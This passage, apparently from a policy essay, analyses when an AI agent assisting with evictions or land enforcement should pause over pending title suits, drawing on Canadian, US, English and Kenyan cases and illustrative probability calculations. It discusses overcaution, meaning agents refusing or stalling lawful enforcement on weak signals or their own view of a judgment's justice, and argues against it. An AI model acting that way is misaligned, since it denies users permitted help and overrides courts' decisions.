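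The company knows about the lawsuit, so a careful agent could also find it in the company's files. A contractor clearing the site may know much less. If the contractor's agent checks only the land record, it will report that nobody disputes the company's ownership.

But an agent should not pause for every act on claimed land. In *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners' property titles*, John Carpay, who heads an advocacy group critical of recent title rulings, says roughly 80 percent of British Columbia is under active Aboriginal title claims, counting both lawsuits and negotiations. Even if that figure is too high, an agent that paused for every claim would stop a large share of ordinary evictions in the province. A landlord's right to evict a tenant for unpaid rent usually doesn't depend on who held the land in 1846. The man in the cabin is different, because his right to stay may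 depend on the nations' claim.

### The case against years of restraint

The companies made a serious argument that registering the certificates would restrain their trade until the case ended and give the nations leverage before they had proved anything. Shevchuk (2024), in *Aboriginal title*, notes that the prospect of tying up the land for years was not enough on its own to defeat the request, so the companies had to attack the legal basis for registration. But they were probably right about the delay, since the suit behind *Uukw* took 13 years to reach its 1997 judgment.

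*Haida Nation*, a 2004 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada, gives some support to both sides. The Haida claimed title to land where the province had licensed Weyerhaeuser to log, but had not yet proved it. The government argued that they should ask for an interim injunction, and that it had no duty to consult them until they proved title.

The Court disagreed. Gregory recounts that it called an injunction imperfect relief because it is all or nothing. Judges weighing the balance of convenience tend to protect jobs and government revenue, so the claimants often lose. If they win, the injunction may last for decades while the case continues, which could harm the other side unnecessarily and give the winner less reason to compromise. The Court held that the government must consult the group even before the group proves its title. The stronger the claim, the more the government must do, but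 private companies have no such duty.

These objections also apply to an AI agent. If the agent withheld all help until the title case ended, it would impose something close to an injunction, without a judge and possibly for more than ten years. A pause should depend on a question that someone can answer sooner. An agent working for a provincial ministry could ask for the record of consultation before it helped issue a logging permit, since the duty to consult exists whether or not the land record mentions the claim. A private company's agent could ask whether the government consulted the group before permitting the company to log.

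The consultation record is an imperfect signal too, because the government creates it and has an interest in finding that it consulted enough. It is also of little use in a dispute like the one over the cabin, where the company may not need a permit at all. But unlike a certificate, it does not depend on whether a registrar can record Aboriginal title.

### Private land after *Cowichan*

On 7 August 2025, after a 513-day trial, the Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled that the Cowichan Tribes held Aboriginal title to land in Richmond, near Vancouver, some of it privately owned. BLG (2026) calls this the first such declaration over private land in Canadian history. According to Cassels (2025), the court treated Aboriginal title as senior to fee simple and held that the province's Land Title Act did not protect private owners against it.

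The defendants also argued that a buyer who had paid in good faith, without notice, should be protected, but OKT's *The historic Cowichan decision* reports that this defence failed. The Wolastoqey nations had worried that a lack of notice would help later buyers. If the *Cowichan* reasoning stands, a lack of notice can also harm buyers, because a clear search of British Columbia's land register would not protect them from an Aboriginal title claim that registrars had no power to record.

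An agent that searched court records for the owner's name during those 513 days could also have missed the case. Montrose Properties, the largest landowner in the area, owned land covered by the case but was not a party to the trial. It later tried to reopen the trial, as Powless (2026) reports in *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case*, but the judge refused. Blakes' *B.C. Court dismisses private landowner's application to reopen trial* says she thought an appeal was the proper way to challenge the decision, and did not want to encourage outsiders to "wait and see" how a trial ended before joining it.

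*Cowichan* does not mean an agent should stop evictions in Richmond. The Cowichan did not ask the court to invalidate private titles, and Carpay acknowledges that the Cowichan and the province have said private owners will not be displaced. He says the main arguments in the appeal will take place in November 2027.

New Brunswick's Court of Appeal reached the opposite result on 11 December 2025. Mandell Pinder's *J.D. Irving, Limited et al. v. Wolastoqey Nation, 2025 NBCA 129* explains that a judge had already removed the companies as parties to the Wolastoqey lawsuit but had left open a declaration covering their land. The appeal court ruled out that declaration. Hamilton (2026), in *The New Brunswick Court of Appeal Weighs in on Aboriginal Title*, summarises the holding as a bar on such declarations wherever the Crown has granted the land to private owners.

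According to Emond's *Wolastoqey Litigation Update Summer 2026* (2026), the judges thought it unfair to declare title over private land when its owners were not before the court. Without declaring title, a trial judge may still find that the nations have title to the land and order the Crown to compensate them.

The Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear the nations' appeal on 28 May 2026. It gave no reasons, so the refusal does not mean it agreed with the ruling. Blakes' *Supreme Court of Canada denies leave to appeal in Wolastoqey Nation* concludes that the decision remains the law in New Brunswick. Woodward & Company's *Wolastoqey Nation leave to appeal dismissed* reports that the Cowichan's lawyers welcomed the refusal because they wanted the Court to decide the question after a full trial rather than on a pre-trial appeal.

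A docket entry for an Aboriginal title suit therefore carries different weight in the two provinces. In New Brunswick, the Wolastoqey suit can no longer produce a declaration of title over the company's parcel, so it is weaker evidence against the company's right to remove the man from the cabin. In British Columbia, a similar suit could produce such a declaration unless an appeal court rules otherwise. Cassels' *Supreme Court of Canada Denies Leave in Wolastoqey Nation's Aboriginal Title Claim* (2026) adds that the New Brunswick claim will now proceed without private landowners as parties, so a search of only the current parties would miss the companies whose land it still concerns.

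### Nootka Island

The Nuchatlaht case does not raise the question of private land, but it presents another difficulty for an agent because courts have drawn the title's boundary in different places. The trial judge recognised only about 11 square kilometres, mostly along the coast. The nation had pointed to 8,386 trees from which people had stripped bark or cut wood, some dating back as far as 1541. The judge was not persuaded that this proved enough use of the interior, and granted no title above an elevation of 100 metres.

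On 2 April 2026 the British Columbia Court of Appeal extended the title to the whole claim area, about 201 square kilometres. JFK Law's *BC Court of Appeal Confirms Aboriginal Title to Entire Claim Area* says the court rejected the trial judge's site-by-site approach to occupation. According to Fasken's *Aboriginal title and evidence of past use* (2026), courts may infer that a group occupied a wider area even without proof that it used every part intensively. The title of Gowling WLG's *Bringing Aboriginal title claims within reach* suggests that the ruling could make it easier for other nations to bring claims. If they need less evidence, they may also need less money to sue.

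The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 15 October 2026 to hear the province's appeal. Ha-Shilth-Sa expects a decision in late summer or autumn 2027, though the Court has not set a schedule. The province argues that the ruling will affect consultation and treaty negotiations far beyond the island.

Suppose a logging company asks an agent to plan the clearing of a site on northern Nootka Island, 300 metres above sea level. Under the trial judgment, the site was outside the title area. Since April 2026 it has been inside, and it may fall outside again next year. On the reasoning in *Uukw*, the registrar could not record the nation's title even after the nation had won. The agent would have to find the judgments, compare the site with their maps and elevations, and check whether any court had suspended the April ruling during the appeal.

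## Historical and recent dispossessions tested against the signals

The lockout example leaves open who owns the house. Records of past dispossessions often show who sued, what the judges ordered and who lost the land, so they can be used to test three versions of the check. Under the pending-suit rule, an agent pauses if anyone has an open case against the enforcement. Under the notice rule, it pauses only if the land record contains a notice of a suit or claim. Under the order rule, it pauses only if a stay or injunction is in force.

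The older cases long predate AI, so it helps to imagine a government clerk who follows every rule and can search any docket.

### Lone Wolf and the opening of the reservation

In the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867, the United States promised the Kiowa and Comanche that no treaty giving up common land on their reservation would be valid unless three quarters of the adult men signed it. The Apache tribe shared the reservation, which is now part of Oklahoma. In October 1892, 456 men signed an agreement to exchange the reservation for individual plots and $2 million. The government's agent certified that the tribes had 562 adult men. By that count, 456 signatures were enough.

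The tribes soon objected that interpreters had misled them and that too few men had signed. In 1899 the Secretary of the Interior checked a payment roll and told the Senate that the agreement was 23 signatures short if adulthood began at 21, and 87 short if it began at 18. Congress ratified it anyway on 6 June 1900, with changes the tribes had not approved. It did so in a section added to a bill whose title mentioned only a reservation in Idaho.

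According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued the Secretary of the Interior and two other officials in Washington on 6 June 1901. The trial court refused a temporary injunction on 21 June and ruled for the officials on 26 June. While his appeal was pending, the President proclaimed on 4 July that the surplus land would open to settlers on 6 August. The Supreme Court ruled against the tribes on 5 January 1903, 17 months after the land opened.

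On the day the land opened, the pending-suit rule would have required the clerk to pause. The order rule would not have, and the notice rule probably would not have either, because the judgment mentions no recorded notice and Congress had only just authorised the counties where someone might have recorded one. Even the pending-suit rule would have worked only if the clerk searched in Washington, far from the land. It would also have come too late for most of the individual plots, which the Secretary said he had approved before the suit.

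How long the clerk paused would have depended on what the clerk was waiting for. If the clerk waited only to learn whether a judge would stop the opening for now, the pause would have ended after 15 days, when the injunction was refused, and the land would have opened on schedule. If the clerk waited for the last appeal, the reservation would have stayed closed until 1903. That would have kept settlers off the land while the tribes could still win, but it might have broken the law, because Congress had allowed officials to postpone the opening by at most eight months from 6 December 1900, to 6 August 1901.

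The longer pause also would not have told the tribes whether enough men had signed, because Justice White did not decide that question. He held that Congress had the power to override the treaty, that courts had to presume Congress acted in good faith, and that only Congress could address complaints about fraud and missing signatures.

### Enclosure by Act of Parliament

In England, common rights let people graze animals or gather fuel on land that someone else owned. Landowners used Acts of Parliament to end these rights and divide the land into separate private holdings, a process called enclosure. Most villagers who lost their common rights never had a lawsuit.

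In the seventeenth century, landowners who had agreed to enclose often asked the Court of Chancery to confirm the agreement, sometimes in a suit they had arranged among themselves. In the eighteenth century they turned increasingly to Parliament. The main owners petitioned for a private Act covering their parish or manor. A committee heard objections, but it measured consent mostly by the value of people's land, so one large owner could outweigh dozens of cottagers. The Act then named commissioners, who invited claims, surveyed the land and issued an award that gave each plot to an owner.

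Some disputes over individual claims still reached the courts, but a search for a case against the enclosure itself would normally have found nothing, and all three rules would have allowed it to go ahead. With the arranged Chancery suits, the pending-suit rule would have made the opposite error by pausing an enclosure on which both sides agreed.

A clerk could have learned more from the petitions against the bill and the claims made to the commissioners. Even these records would have missed a cottager who had always grazed a cow on the common but could not prove a legal right. A pause would also have needed a different justification, since the Act made the enclosure lawful and no court was due to rule on it.

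### The injunction in Embobut forest

Officials evicted the Sengwer of western Kenya despite a judge's order, as Amnesty International's *Families Torn Apart* describes. On 15 March 2013 the government announced that everyone living in Embobut forest would have to resettle elsewhere. A week later, Sengwer representatives filed a petition in the High Court at Eldoret. On 26 March the judge ordered government agencies not to interfere with the community's "occupation, control and quiet enjoyment" of its land in the forest.

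The judge renewed the order at intervals. On 12 December, however, a senior official gave everyone in the forest until 3 January 2014 to leave. Kenya Forest Service guards and police moved in on 5 January to begin evictions, although the injunction ran until 6 February. The burnings affected between 800 and 1,500 homes. Forest Peoples Programme's *Kenyan Government torches hundreds of Sengwer homes in the forest glades*, an advocacy group's account, also says the evictions began despite the injunction.

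Officials told Amnesty International that the Sengwer had been fully consulted and had agreed to leave. The government had offered 400,000 Kenyan shillings, about $4,600, to each person on its compensation list. But the petition rejected relocation, and members of the government's task force said that staying in the forest had never been open to negotiation.

The pending-suit rule would have required an agent to pause from 22 March 2013, and the order rule from 26 March. These accounts do not mention a recorded notice.

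Later versions of the injunction were harder to interpret. They told the agencies to "maintain the status quo", and the Forest Service argued that the forest had had no permanent residents since the 2014 evictions. On that reading, anyone its guards found there was a newcomer they could remove, so an eviction that broke the first order would have justified further evictions. An AI agent that read only the latest version could have accepted this argument. It should have checked the first order to see what the judge meant to preserve.

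In December 2016 the judge wrote that nobody occupying the forest should be evicted but that no one new could settle there. At the same hearing he said that nobody was living there. Amnesty International says that every independent visitor since 2014, and even an official study, found people living there. One of the Sengwer's lawyers noted that the spoken remark was not a court order. An agent searching the docket would have found the written version, which was clearer.

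The Sengwer also asked the court to hold the agencies in contempt. In February 2015 the judge found that officials had evicted people despite his orders, but he declined to punish the officials because nobody had proved that the agencies had received the injunction. An AI agent that showed the order to an official and recorded the time could have supplied that proof.

It is more doubtful that a pause would have saved any houses. The guards, like the municipal crews at Jahangirpuri, could carry on without any software. But the Forest Service also paid Sengwer scouts to help find houses in the forest. An AI system could do similar work from aerial images, and if the agency came to depend on one, a pause could slow the evictions.

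### The Mau Forest and a judgment from Arusha

The Ogiek, who have traditionally lived by hunting, gathering and beekeeping in Kenya's Mau Forest, won their main case abroad. On 26 May 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights, which sits in Arusha, Tanzania, held that Kenya had violated their rights, including their right to property, and ordered the government to remedy the violations within a reasonable time. On 23 June 2022 it ordered Kenya to survey the Ogiek's ancestral land with them, grant them collective title and pay 157.85 million shillings in compensation.

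In *Ogiek Council of Elders, Narok Chapter v Attorney General & 2 others* (2024), Kenya's Environment and Land Court summarised a community leader's sworn account of evictions at Sasimwani. He said a forest official told him on 25 October 2023 that the community should gather its children in one place because evictions were coming. He said officers destroyed homes there on 2 November, including his own, and that he had seen no written notice.

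Mongabay's *Kenyan government again evicts Ogiek communities from Mau Forest* (2023) reports an Ogiek organisation's figure of 700 affected families. That may be too high, since the community leader counted 766 Ogiek adults in the area. Lawyers later told the African Court that the evictions had displaced more than 700 people, which fits the leader's count better.

The head of the Forest Service told Mongabay that the service was removing people who had settled and farmed illegally, and was not targeting the Ogiek. A regional commissioner said recognising the Ogiek as indigenous did not entitle them to farm or build permanent houses in the forest. In court, the Attorney General argued that the Ogiek were trying to relitigate the African Court's judgment and had "illegally invaded" the forest after earlier evictions. He also said protecting the forest was in the public interest.

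A search of Kenyan dockets on the morning of 2 November would probably have found no case against this eviction. The Ogiek's application to the court in Narok is dated 3 November, and their petition in Nakuru complained of evictions already under way. The pending-suit rule would have worked only if the agent had also searched the court records in Arusha, where the judges had said in 2022 that they would later hold a hearing on whether Kenya had complied.

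The order rule is harder to apply to the African Court's judgments because they were not stays or injunctions in the usual sense. The main orders require Kenya to survey, title, consult and pay. But another requires it to adopt measures to guarantee that the violations do not happen again, and the 2017 judgment had treated the earlier evictions as violations. An agent that looked only for the words "stay" or "injunction" would have missed a ruling that made the eviction very hard to defend.

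The Kenyan government had also made the judgments harder to find by failing to publish them as ordered. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights had given it six months to publish summaries in the official Gazette and a national newspaper, and to put the full judgments on a government website. In *African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights v. Republic of Kenya* (2025), the Court found that the government still had not done so, which the government blamed on a political transition. A Kenyan human rights group had placed the orders in a newspaper in March 2024, four months after the evictions.

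Other institutions objected during the evictions. ICCA Consortium's *Alert Ogiek Indigenous Peoples Mau Narok evicted despite African Court judgments* (2023) reports that Kenya's ombudsman advised the government to stop, and that the national human rights commission asked it to do the same on 6 November. None of the three rules covers such warnings.

A Kenyan judge issued an order on 10 November, eight days after the demolition at Sasimwani. According to The Standard's *Court stops eviction of Ogiek from Mau forest*, the Nakuru court suspended "the ongoing evictions" from the whole Mau Forest Complex. The Standard dates a similar order from Narok to 23 November, while Mongabay's *Violent evictions are latest ordeal for Kenya's Ogiek seeking land rights* (2023) dates a court-ordered halt to 15 November. Because the reports give different dates, an agent would have had to get the date from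 the court.

Even the court's own documents could mislead an agent. On 19 March 2024 the Narok judge dismissed the Ogiek's application, which looks like a defeat on the docket. His reason was that they already had an order from Nakuru and were "forum shopping", or asking a second court for the same thing. An agent that took the dismissal as permission to evict would have been wrong unless the Nakuru order had since ended, and the judge said the Ogiek had not told him that it had.

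His ruling also gives two dates for the Nakuru order, 10 November 2023 and 18 December 2020. The second is almost certainly a mistake, because Macharia (2023), in *Why court pushed orders barring Ogiek eviction to January 2024*, reports that the Nakuru court extended the order on 18 December 2023. An agent relying on the wrong date would have treated the order as more than three years old.

In a later case, Ogiek petitioners asked a Kenyan court to stop evictions from four villages in the eastern Mau. Nation's *Ogiek lose court bid to settle in eastern Mau villages* reports that Justice Odeny dismissed the petition because other courts had already issued the necessary orders. She told the petitioners to have those orders enforced instead of filing again. The pending-suit rule therefore protects people while their case is undecided, but may no longer detect the dispute once they win and the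 case closes.

The African Court's 2025 decision could mislead an agent in a similar way. The judges declined to issue new emergency measures against evictions, reasoning that full compliance with the existing orders would make new measures unnecessary. But in the same decision they told Kenya to stop any conduct that might undermine those orders. At a hearing in June 2025, six months before the decision, Kenya had said it was doing its best but was short of money, needed more time and had to balance the claims of other communities in the forest.

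*From declaratory justice to enforceable authority* (Claridge, 2026) gives one example of an outside request that may have worked. In November 2009 the African Commission, a separate human rights body, asked Kenya to suspend a 14-day eviction notice, and the Ogiek were not evicted that time. Claridge used to be the Ogiek's lead counsel, and the government may have had other reasons for not evicting them.

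### Results

The table applies each rule at the moment when enforcement began, except in the last row.

| Enforcement | Pending-suit rule | Notice rule | Order rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache lands, 6 August 1901 | Pause | Probably no pause | No pause |
| Enclosure under a typical private Act | No pause | No pause | No pause |
| Eviction of the Sengwer, January 2014 | Pause | No notice mentioned | Pause |
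| Eviction of the Ogiek, 2 November 2023, searching only Kenyan courts | Probably no pause | No notice mentioned | No pause |
| The same eviction, searching the African Court too | Pause, if the compliance stage counts as pending | No notice mentioned | Depends on whether a final judgment counts as an order |
| Any further eviction of the Ogiek just after 10 November 2023 | Pause | No notice mentioned | Pause |

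The notice rule does worst because it suits private land that someone might sell, whereas these disputes concerned a reservation, common land and public forests. The Canadian title cases show that claimants may be unable to register such claims even when they try.

The pending-suit rule covers everything the order rule covers, because a judge normally issues an order only in a case that someone has filed. It also covers suits in which no court has ordered a halt. This matters most in *Lone Wolf*, where the trial court had refused an injunction and the appeal was still open.

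### Did hindsight choose the cases?

A reader who knows that guards burned the houses will prefer the rule that requires the most pauses. The comparison is fair only if it also includes people who were in the right and would have lost by waiting.

One such case comes from the Mau Forest, where in 2016 the National Land Commission, a public body, was preparing to resettle Ogiek families in Nessuit and Marioshoni. On 29 August, a group of 4,906 people from those areas filed a petition saying the commission meant to evict them. The Star's *NLC barred from resettling Ogiek community in Nessuit and Marioshoni* (2016) reports that within days a judge stopped the commission and the registrar from marking out new plots or issuing title deeds to the Ogiek until the case was heard. He also lifted the commission's ban on dealings in the existing parcels.

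If the commission had used an AI agent to prepare those deeds, both the pending-suit rule and the order rule would have made the agent pause. The Ogiek would have borne the delay, even though the African Court ruled the next year that Kenya had violated their rights to land in the Mau. They still had no collective title by December 2025, though there is no evidence that this suit was the main cause. The Star does not call the suit a delaying tactic, and some of the 4,906 may have had good titles. The African Court also said that people occupying Ogiek land should get a fair process.

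The notices filed on the Essex House and other Manhattan buildings are a clearer example of abuse, since a judge found that the defendants had filed them in bad faith. The notice rule would have paused a sale by the rightful owners. The pending-suit rule could have paused it too, if the agent had found the Washington lawsuit but had not checked who the parties were. The order rule, the strictest test for pausing, would have let the sale go ahead. That was the best result here, but the same rule offered no protection in Lone Wolf's case.

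In all these cases, a pause favours whoever benefits from leaving the land as it is. At Sasimwani that would have been the Ogiek, and at Nessuit it would have been their opponents. The agent could not have distinguished the two situations just by knowing that a lawsuit or an order existed. It would have had to know who was asking for help and who would lose the land or go without it during the pause.

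A handful of chosen cases cannot show how often each rule goes wrong. To measure that, a researcher could take every eviction in one county over several months, work out what each rule would have done on the day of the lockout, and count how many evictions the courts later reversed. But that study would measure how well the rules agree with the courts. A pause for Lone Wolf would count as a mistake because he lost, even though the Interior Secretary had reported that too few men appeared to have signed. Enclosure would not count as a failure, because no court reversed the Acts.

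## What a clear search proves and when an AI should pause

Lone Wolf, the Sengwer and the Ogiek all got their disputes before a court. An agent searching court records ahead of an ordinary lockout will usually find nothing, and the manager will probably find that reassuring. How reassuring it should be depends on how often the agent would have found a dispute if there had been one.

### From a dispute to a search result

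An agent can find a dispute only if four things happen. Someone has to file a case or record a notice, and the filing has to be in a record the agent can search. A clerk has to index it before the agent looks, and the agent has to match it to the right person or parcel. Multiplying the four chances gives the chance of detection:

> detection = filing × coverage × timely indexing × correct match

Each factor applies only to the disputes that passed the previous ones. Coverage here means the share of *filed* disputes, not all disputes, that the agent can search.

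Suppose managers send an agent 1,000 enforcement requests, and in 100 of them the occupant has a good claim, meaning one a court would uphold if it heard the case. Only 20 percent of these occupants file in time. The agent can search 60 percent of their filings, clerks index 90 percent of those before the search, and the agent correctly matches 90 percent of the indexed filings. The agent therefore detects 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 9.7 percent, of the good claims. It also flags 3 percent of the other 900 requests because of hopeless suits, irrelevant notices and shared names.

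These figures are invented, but the evidence on informal evictions, court websites and the cost of suing makes low filing and patchy coverage plausible.

| | Flagged | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupant has a good claim | about 10 | about 90 | 100 |
| Occupant has no good claim | 27 | 873 | 900 |
| Chance of a good claim | 26% | 9.4% | 10% |

The agent finds about 10 of the 100 good claims. A clear search lowers the chance of a good claim only from 10 percent to 9.4 percent. A flag raises it to about 26 percent, so most flagged requests are still harmless.

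A clear search is weak evidence because the agent gets one almost as often when there is a good claim (90 percent of the time) as when there is none (97 percent). *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for doctors, divides one such rate by the other to get a likelihood ratio, which shows how much a result should change the odds. For a clear search the ratio is 0.93, so the odds of a good claim fall by about 7 percent.

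The primer's example is an exercise test that detects 70 percent of heart disease cases and gives a false alarm in 15 percent of healthy patients. A normal result has a likelihood ratio of 0.35, which cuts the odds of heart disease by about two thirds. A patient with typical chest pain has a 90 percent chance of heart disease before the test and still has a 76 percent chance after a normal result.

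The chance that the occupant has a good claim before the search matters just as much for a lockout. Among tenants who owe rent, perhaps 1 percent have a good claim, and a flag would raise that chance only to about 3 percent. But if the manager mentions that the woman in the house has shown him an older deed in her own name, the chance might be 50 percent before the search, and a clear result would lower it only to 48 percent.

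### What would make a clear search worth more

If 90 percent of the occupants with good claims filed in time and nothing else changed, the agent would find about 44 of them and miss 56. The chance of a good claim would fall to about 6 percent after a clear search and rise to 62 percent after a flag.

If filing instead stayed at 20 percent but the agent could see every filing immediately and never confused two names, it would find 20 good claims and miss 80. A clear search would still leave an 8.4 percent chance of a good claim. On these numbers, helping occupants file would improve the search more than perfecting the software and records would.

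Repeating the search doesn't remove this limit. An agent that ran ten searches and treated each as an independent 9.7 percent chance would calculate a 64 percent chance of finding a good claim. The true chance cannot exceed 20 percent, because the other 80 percent of occupants have filed nothing. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* warns that doctors may combine tests in this way only if the accuracy of one does not depend on the result of another, and that researchers seldom check this.

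An average can also hide large differences between places. Suppose half of the occupants with good claims live in a city where 35 percent of them file and the agent can search 90 percent of the filings. The other half live in rural counties where 5 percent file and the agent can search 30 percent of the filings. With the same indexing and matching as before, the agent would find about 26 percent of the good claims in the city and 1 percent in the counties. A developer that published one accuracy figure for the whole country would mislead a manager in one of those counties.

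### When a pause is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the occupant has a good claim, H the harm of enforcing against someone who does, and K the cost of a needless pause. If the agent helps, the expected harm is pH. If it pauses, the expected cost is (1 − p)K, because the pause is needless only when the claim is bad. The agent should therefore pause when:

> pH > (1 − p)K, or equivalently p > K / (H + K)

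The rule for pausing has the same form as the one Judge Posner (1986) set out for preliminary injunctions in the American case *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*. He wrote that a judge must choose the course that minimises the harm from a mistake, and so should grant the injunction only if the harm of wrongly refusing it, multiplied by the chance that the plaintiff will win, exceeds the harm of wrongly granting it, multiplied by the chance that the plaintiff will lose.

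Posner presented the formula as a summary of what courts already considered, not as a new legal standard, and he conceded that the factors "usually cannot be quantified". Some legal scholars objected strongly to expressing the test as algebra. An agent has even less information than a judge, who normally hears from both sides.

The formula still shows when a search can affect the decision. If H is five times K, the agent should pause when p exceeds 16.7 percent, so it should pause on a flagged request, at 26 percent, but not on a clear one, at 9.4 percent. If H is 20 times K, the threshold falls to 4.8 percent, which is below both figures, so the agent should pause whatever the search finds.

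With these detection figures, the search can change the decision only if H is between about 2.8 and 9.7 times K. A lockout that a court could reverse within days might fall in that range. Demolishing a home would almost certainly exceed it. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* applies the same reasoning to medicine, where a doctor should order a test only if the result could change the treatment.

The answer depends on what counts as a good claim. If a court would uphold only half of the 100 claims, the chances fall to 13 percent for a flagged request and 4.7 percent for a clear one. The agent should then help with both when H is five times K.

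K also depends on how long the pause lasts. Suppose a wrongful lockout would cause $15,000 of harm and each day of delay costs the landlord $50. A 60-day pause costs $3,000, which gives the 16.7 percent threshold. A three-day pause costs $150, which lowers the threshold to about 1 percent. An agent can therefore justify many more short pauses than long ones, provided someone can learn something useful in three days.

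O'Keefe and colleagues expect a law-following agent to recognise when an action carries an "undue risk" of breaking the law, but they do not say how much risk is undue. A developer could use the threshold to put a number on undue risk to the occupant. The developer would have to choose H and K itself, because the manager loses from a pause and the occupant suffers the harm, so each has a reason to exaggerate their own loss.

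Letting the model decide whether to check court records could also go wrong. Lawfare's workshop proceedings describe research in which human jurors judging negligence gave much more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness, and language models did the same. A model might therefore skip the court records check because few other companies make it.

The formula does not apply once the agent finds a binding order. If a judge has forbidden the lockout, the agent must stop even if the woman will probably lose her case.

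### Asking the occupant

An agent can look for evidence beyond the court records before deciding whether to help or pause. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without further tests above the upper one. Another test is worth its risks only when the probability falls between them. For a lockout, the extra test could be a phone call to the occupant.

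Suppose that after a clear search someone phones the occupant to ask whether she disputes the eviction, and pauses if she does. Suppose also that 60 percent of the occupants whose good claims the search missed object, as do 10 percent of the other occupants. If the occupant objects, the chance that she has a good claim rises from 9.4 percent to 38 percent. If she doesn't, it falls to 4.4 percent, just below the 4.8 percent threshold that applies when H is 20 times K, so the call can change a decision that the search could not.

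The table compares four policies over the same 1,000 requests. K is the cost of one needless pause. Each wrongful enforcement costs 5 or 20 times K, and each phone call costs 0.02 times K, so if a needless pause costs $1,000, a call costs $20.

| Policy | Total cost if H = 5K | Total cost if H = 20K |
|---|---|---|
| Help with every request | 500 | 2,000 |
| Search, and pause only for flags | 478 | 1,833 |
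| Pause for every request | 900 | 900 |
| Search, pause for flags, and phone everyone else | 314 | 856 |

The search alone saves only 4 percent when H is five times K, even though its result decides every case. Adding the phone call saves 37 percent. These totals assume a pause always prevents a wrongful lockout, which is optimistic because the manager could book the locksmith himself.

More people may object once they learn that an objection delays an eviction. When H is five times K, the phone call still does better than the search alone if fewer than about 29 percent of occupants without good claims object. An unanswered call should not count as agreement.

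A tenant could take a call from the landlord's AI system as a threat and move out. The system should ask whether she has been to court or objects to the eviction, and explain how to reply, without demanding that she leave.

### The argument for pausing

The case for the check has three premises:

1. Court and land records are public, so an agent can check the user's account cheaply.
2. Courts decide who is right, so the agent only has to know whether the question is before one.
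3. People can usually recover from a delay, but often cannot recover from losing a home.

If all three premises hold, an agent should pause before enforcing a claim when the records show that a court has not yet decided whether the user may enforce it. Each premise has a serious problem.

### A clear search treated as permission

Public records are easy to check, but a manager may come to trust the check too much. Suppose staff used to discover 20 of the 100 good claims by talking to occupants. If they stop asking because the agent reports "no order found", the office will catch only about 10, leaving occupants with half the protection they had before the check.

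A company could also use the clear result to defend itself. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable, and that a responsible director has to weigh the burden of an available precaution against the seriousness of the harm. The company could say its search was that precaution. A court would have reason to give that defense little weight if the search could find only one good claim in ten and nobody had made a $20 phone call.

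This is a good reason to limit what a clear search can justify, but not to stop searching. The agent should take a clear result to mean only that one reason to pause is absent, and should never use it to skip a step the manager would otherwise have taken. Its report to the manager should also say that the search cannot find disputes nobody has filed.

### Cheap vetoes and valid judgments

Under the second premise, an open case is a reason to wait for a judge, but if every filing stops the agent, people with hopeless claims will file more often. In the example, the agent wrongly flags 27 requests. When H is five times K, a flag no longer justifies a pause once that number passes about 49, or 5.4 percent of the 900. If it passed 9.7 percent, a flag would make a good claim less likely than before the search. Both thresholds assume that people with good claims do not start filing more often too.

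Courts make claimants take some of the risk when they ask for a halt. In *American Hospital Supply*, a distributor of surgical staplers had to post a $5 million bond to get its injunction against the manufacturer, which the bond would compensate if the injunction proved wrong. A borrower who files a chatbot-drafted complaint to stop an agent does not have to post a bond.

The best reply is a short pause tied to a request for a stay or injunction. The agent could wait a few days for the claimant to ask a judge to halt the enforcement. If the claimant asks, the agent waits for the ruling, and the judge can reject a weak request or require a bond. If nobody asks, the agent goes ahead. This would fail occupants who cannot find a lawyer in a few days, so the agent should tell the occupant about the deadline and give her the court's contact details.

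A company with a valid judgment has a stronger complaint. A court has ruled in its favour and no judge has stayed the ruling, yet a private software developer is holding up enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a similar concentration of power, because one trial judge's reading of the law could change the behaviour of every law-following agent. They suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country. A developer whose agents handle evictions in every county could have as much influence through a single default setting, and no panel would review that setting.

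The developer can say that it has no duty to help and that the company can still use a human clerk. That argument is weaker when more offices depend on a few AI systems, and it doesn't work for an agent used by the sheriff, whose job is to carry out judgments.

Looking at what the court decided is fairer. The eviction court did not decide whether the company's deed was forged, so the woman's title suit raises a question no judge has answered. If a judge has considered that suit and refused to halt the eviction, the agent should go ahead.

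That rule would not have helped Lone Wolf, because the trial court refused to halt the opening of the reservation. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) asks whether AI systems should give effect to unjust laws, and warns that strict compliance can be unjust or harmful. Checking court records cannot answer that question. An agent that refused to help because it thought a judgment was unjust would be deciding the merits itself, which the second premise leaves to the courts.

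### Small landlords and rightful owners

The third premise is harder to accept when the user is a small landlord than when it is a large company. Suppose the landlord owns one flat, pays a mortgage of $1,200 a month and has a tenant who has stopped paying rent. A two-month pause may cost her $2,400 she does not have, and if the tenant has no money, she will never recover the lost rent. In *American Hospital Supply*, the distributor's loss counted as irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and could not have paid damages.

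The delay can also harm a rightful owner who is trying to get back into her home. If a relative forged a deed, moved in and then sued to keep the house, an agent that paused would keep the owner out. K could then be as large as H, which would raise the threshold to 50 percent, so the agent should not pause for a flagged request at 26 percent.

A developer can allow for this by using a lower H/K ratio when the user has also lost a home, and by keeping the pause short when a small landlord is losing rent. The developer cannot rely on the user to say which group they belong to, because any company could claim to be a struggling owner. A deed, a mortgage statement or a previous address would be better evidence.

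The other half of the premise is not always true either, because the law can reverse some wrongful enforcement. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could cancel the legal effect of what a lawless agent did, for example by letting someone withdraw from a contract that the agent tricked them into signing. A court could also cancel a wrongful transfer of title, but it could not undo a demolition. The third premise is therefore strongest for demolitions and lockouts of people with nowhere else to go.

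### Matching the response to the evidence

These objections are reasons against a rule that makes an agent pause for every signal. It could instead match its response to what it finds and to how much harm enforcement could do.

| What the agent finds | What it should do | When it can go ahead |
|---|---|---|
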